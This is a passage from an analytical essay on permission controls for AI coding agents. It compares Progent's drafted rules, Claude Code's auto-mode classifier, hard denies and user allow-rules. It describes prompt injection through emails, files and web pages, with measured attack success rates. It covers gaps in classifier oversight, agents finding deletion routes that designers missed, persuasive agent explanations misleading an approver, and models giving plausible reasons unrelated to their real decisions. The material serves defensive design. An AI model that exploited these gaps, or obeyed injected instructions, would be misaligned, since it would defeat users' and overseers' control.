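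In one set of tests where attackers tried to redirect the agent, Progent reduced their success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. In another, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both, the agent completed its tasks about as often as before. However, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user, so these results don't depend on the solver's guarantee. On the first set, the initial rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and having a person review those rules and every expansion reduced it to 0%. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to check.

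Progent's guarantee covers tool calls but not their consequences. If the rules permit "make clean", Progent will allow it even in a project where it removes the source code instead of old build files. The rules also can't stop an agent from giving its user bad advice or choosing a worse product among those it is allowed to buy.

Progent also has to interpret what the user wanted, but it does so when the rules are drafted rather than at each tool call. This lets student1 read the draft before the agent starts and notice that it permits deletions in "notes". If nobody reads the draft, the rules will enforce a language model's guess about what "clean up" meant.

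Shi and colleagues argue that existing policy languages, including Amazon's Cedar, don't suit agents because agents' needs change during a task. This seems too pessimistic for fixed limits. A Cedar policy could permanently forbid the combination of the agent as user, deletion as operation and the notes folder as resource. Writing new rules for each task is harder in any policy language.

### Rules that users write themselves

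*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. The problem appears serious in Claude Code, where 49.5% of active command-line users had, by June 2026, written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can.

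The users who granted very broad permissions were presumably tired of prompts, much as the administrators in the study by Xu and colleagues wanted to resolve complaints quickly. A policy this broad is easy to read and verify, but it provides almost no protection. Auto mode ignores these permissions and applies users' narrower rules before it consults the classifier.

Organisations can also add "hard denies", which users can't override in auto mode even by asking for the action. A hard deny works only if the classifier correctly classifies the action as forbidden, so a hard deny against sending data outside gives a weaker guarantee than a rule that blocks every outside address.

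The setting that chooses the decision maker needs protection too. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings files can't switch on auto mode. Otherwise, someone could share a project that changes who or what approves the agent's actions on another person's computer.

### Instructions in what the agent reads

The emails, web pages and files an agent reads might contain instructions from somebody other than the user. In a prompt injection attack, the agent follows those instructions instead of the user's. This is a permission problem because the attacker doesn't need access to the user's mailbox if the agent can read it and send messages.

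A rule that limits who an agent can message works whatever the agent has read. A learned decision maker may be vulnerable to manipulation if it reads the same text as the agent, much as an access model is vulnerable when requesters can edit the metadata it uses. Anthropic's classifier avoids much of this risk because it doesn't receive tool results. In Progent, a model decides whether the rules might need updating without seeing the latest tool result, but it reads that result when it drafts an update.

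Withholding this text can leave the classifier without information it needs. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a job and the agent tries to cancel job 123. The classifier can't tell whether the agent found that number in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against prompt injection, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But even with permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the test can't show how much protection the classifier added. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) has asked for more independent confirmation. *Agentic-ZTA* uses agents that read both policies and request details as text, but doesn't test them against prompt injection.

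### Reasons that a model writes down

*Agentic-ZTA* claims that decisions stay auditable because it records each agent's reasons and the rules it retrieved. These records are easier to read than a list of scores for DLBAC's inputs. But the model also generates the reasons, and it can give a plausible one that had little to do with its decision. The retrieved rules don't establish how the model decided either, since it may have misread or ignored them.

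An auditor can also test a model's stated reason by changing the facts and running the model again. If the model gives outdated software as its reason for denying a drone access, the auditor can mark the software as current. A second denial would show that the reason was at least incomplete. If the model grants access instead, the software mattered, but this doesn't show that the model applied the right rule. With Progent, the auditor can look up the rule that permitted the call, but may then have to ask why a language model drafted it.

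An agent's persuasive explanations can also mislead the decision maker that approves its actions. Anthropic therefore withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier. When the classifier received both the explanations and the tool results, it did worse on actions that exceeded the user's instructions.

### What carries over from employee access

Approval records for AI agents have almost the same problems as Amazon's. Users of Claude Code now approve 97% of prompts, and the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. A classifier trained and tested on such approvals could approve nearly everything and still look accurate. Asking users afterwards whether they had wanted each action might produce better labels, especially for actions they approved without much thought.

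The comparison between DLBAC and mined rules is a poor guide to how accurate models and rules are at permission decisions for agents, because DLBAC learned from thousands of tuples with the same fields, whereas a language model can read a request unlike any it has seen before. There is little evidence comparing rules and models for agents. CARE and auto mode did about equally well on Wu and colleagues' first set of tasks, but CARE also uses a language model for unclear cases.

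Proofs about written rules carry over to tool calls, so a rule against deletions outside "build" can still limit what a classifier allows if each call must pass both. But the rule has to cover every way of deleting a file, including scripts and edits, and Ji and colleagues' results suggest that agents will find ways the designer forgot. Proving anything similar about the classifier is even less realistic than for DLBAC, because the classifier's input can be any text.

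Nobi and colleagues' results on revoking permissions apply less well to language models. An administrator can revoke a permission by changing the model's instructions, which is much easier than retraining a network. However, the model may still fail to follow the new instructions on some requests, and only testing can show how often.

Permissions for one task can expire when the task ends, so they needn't accumulate as an employee's do over several jobs. Broad rules in users' settings do accumulate, though, and the share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Consent can change within minutes, and Anthropic found that its classifier sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

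The two errors also have different consequences for agents. A false denial can hold up an employee until a supervisor responds, but an agent often only has to try again. If a false grant does 1,000 times as much harm as a false denial, the formula used for Amazon's data gives a threshold of about 0.999. Few decision makers could be that sure what "clean up the project" meant, so the agent should usually ask before taking an irreversible action.
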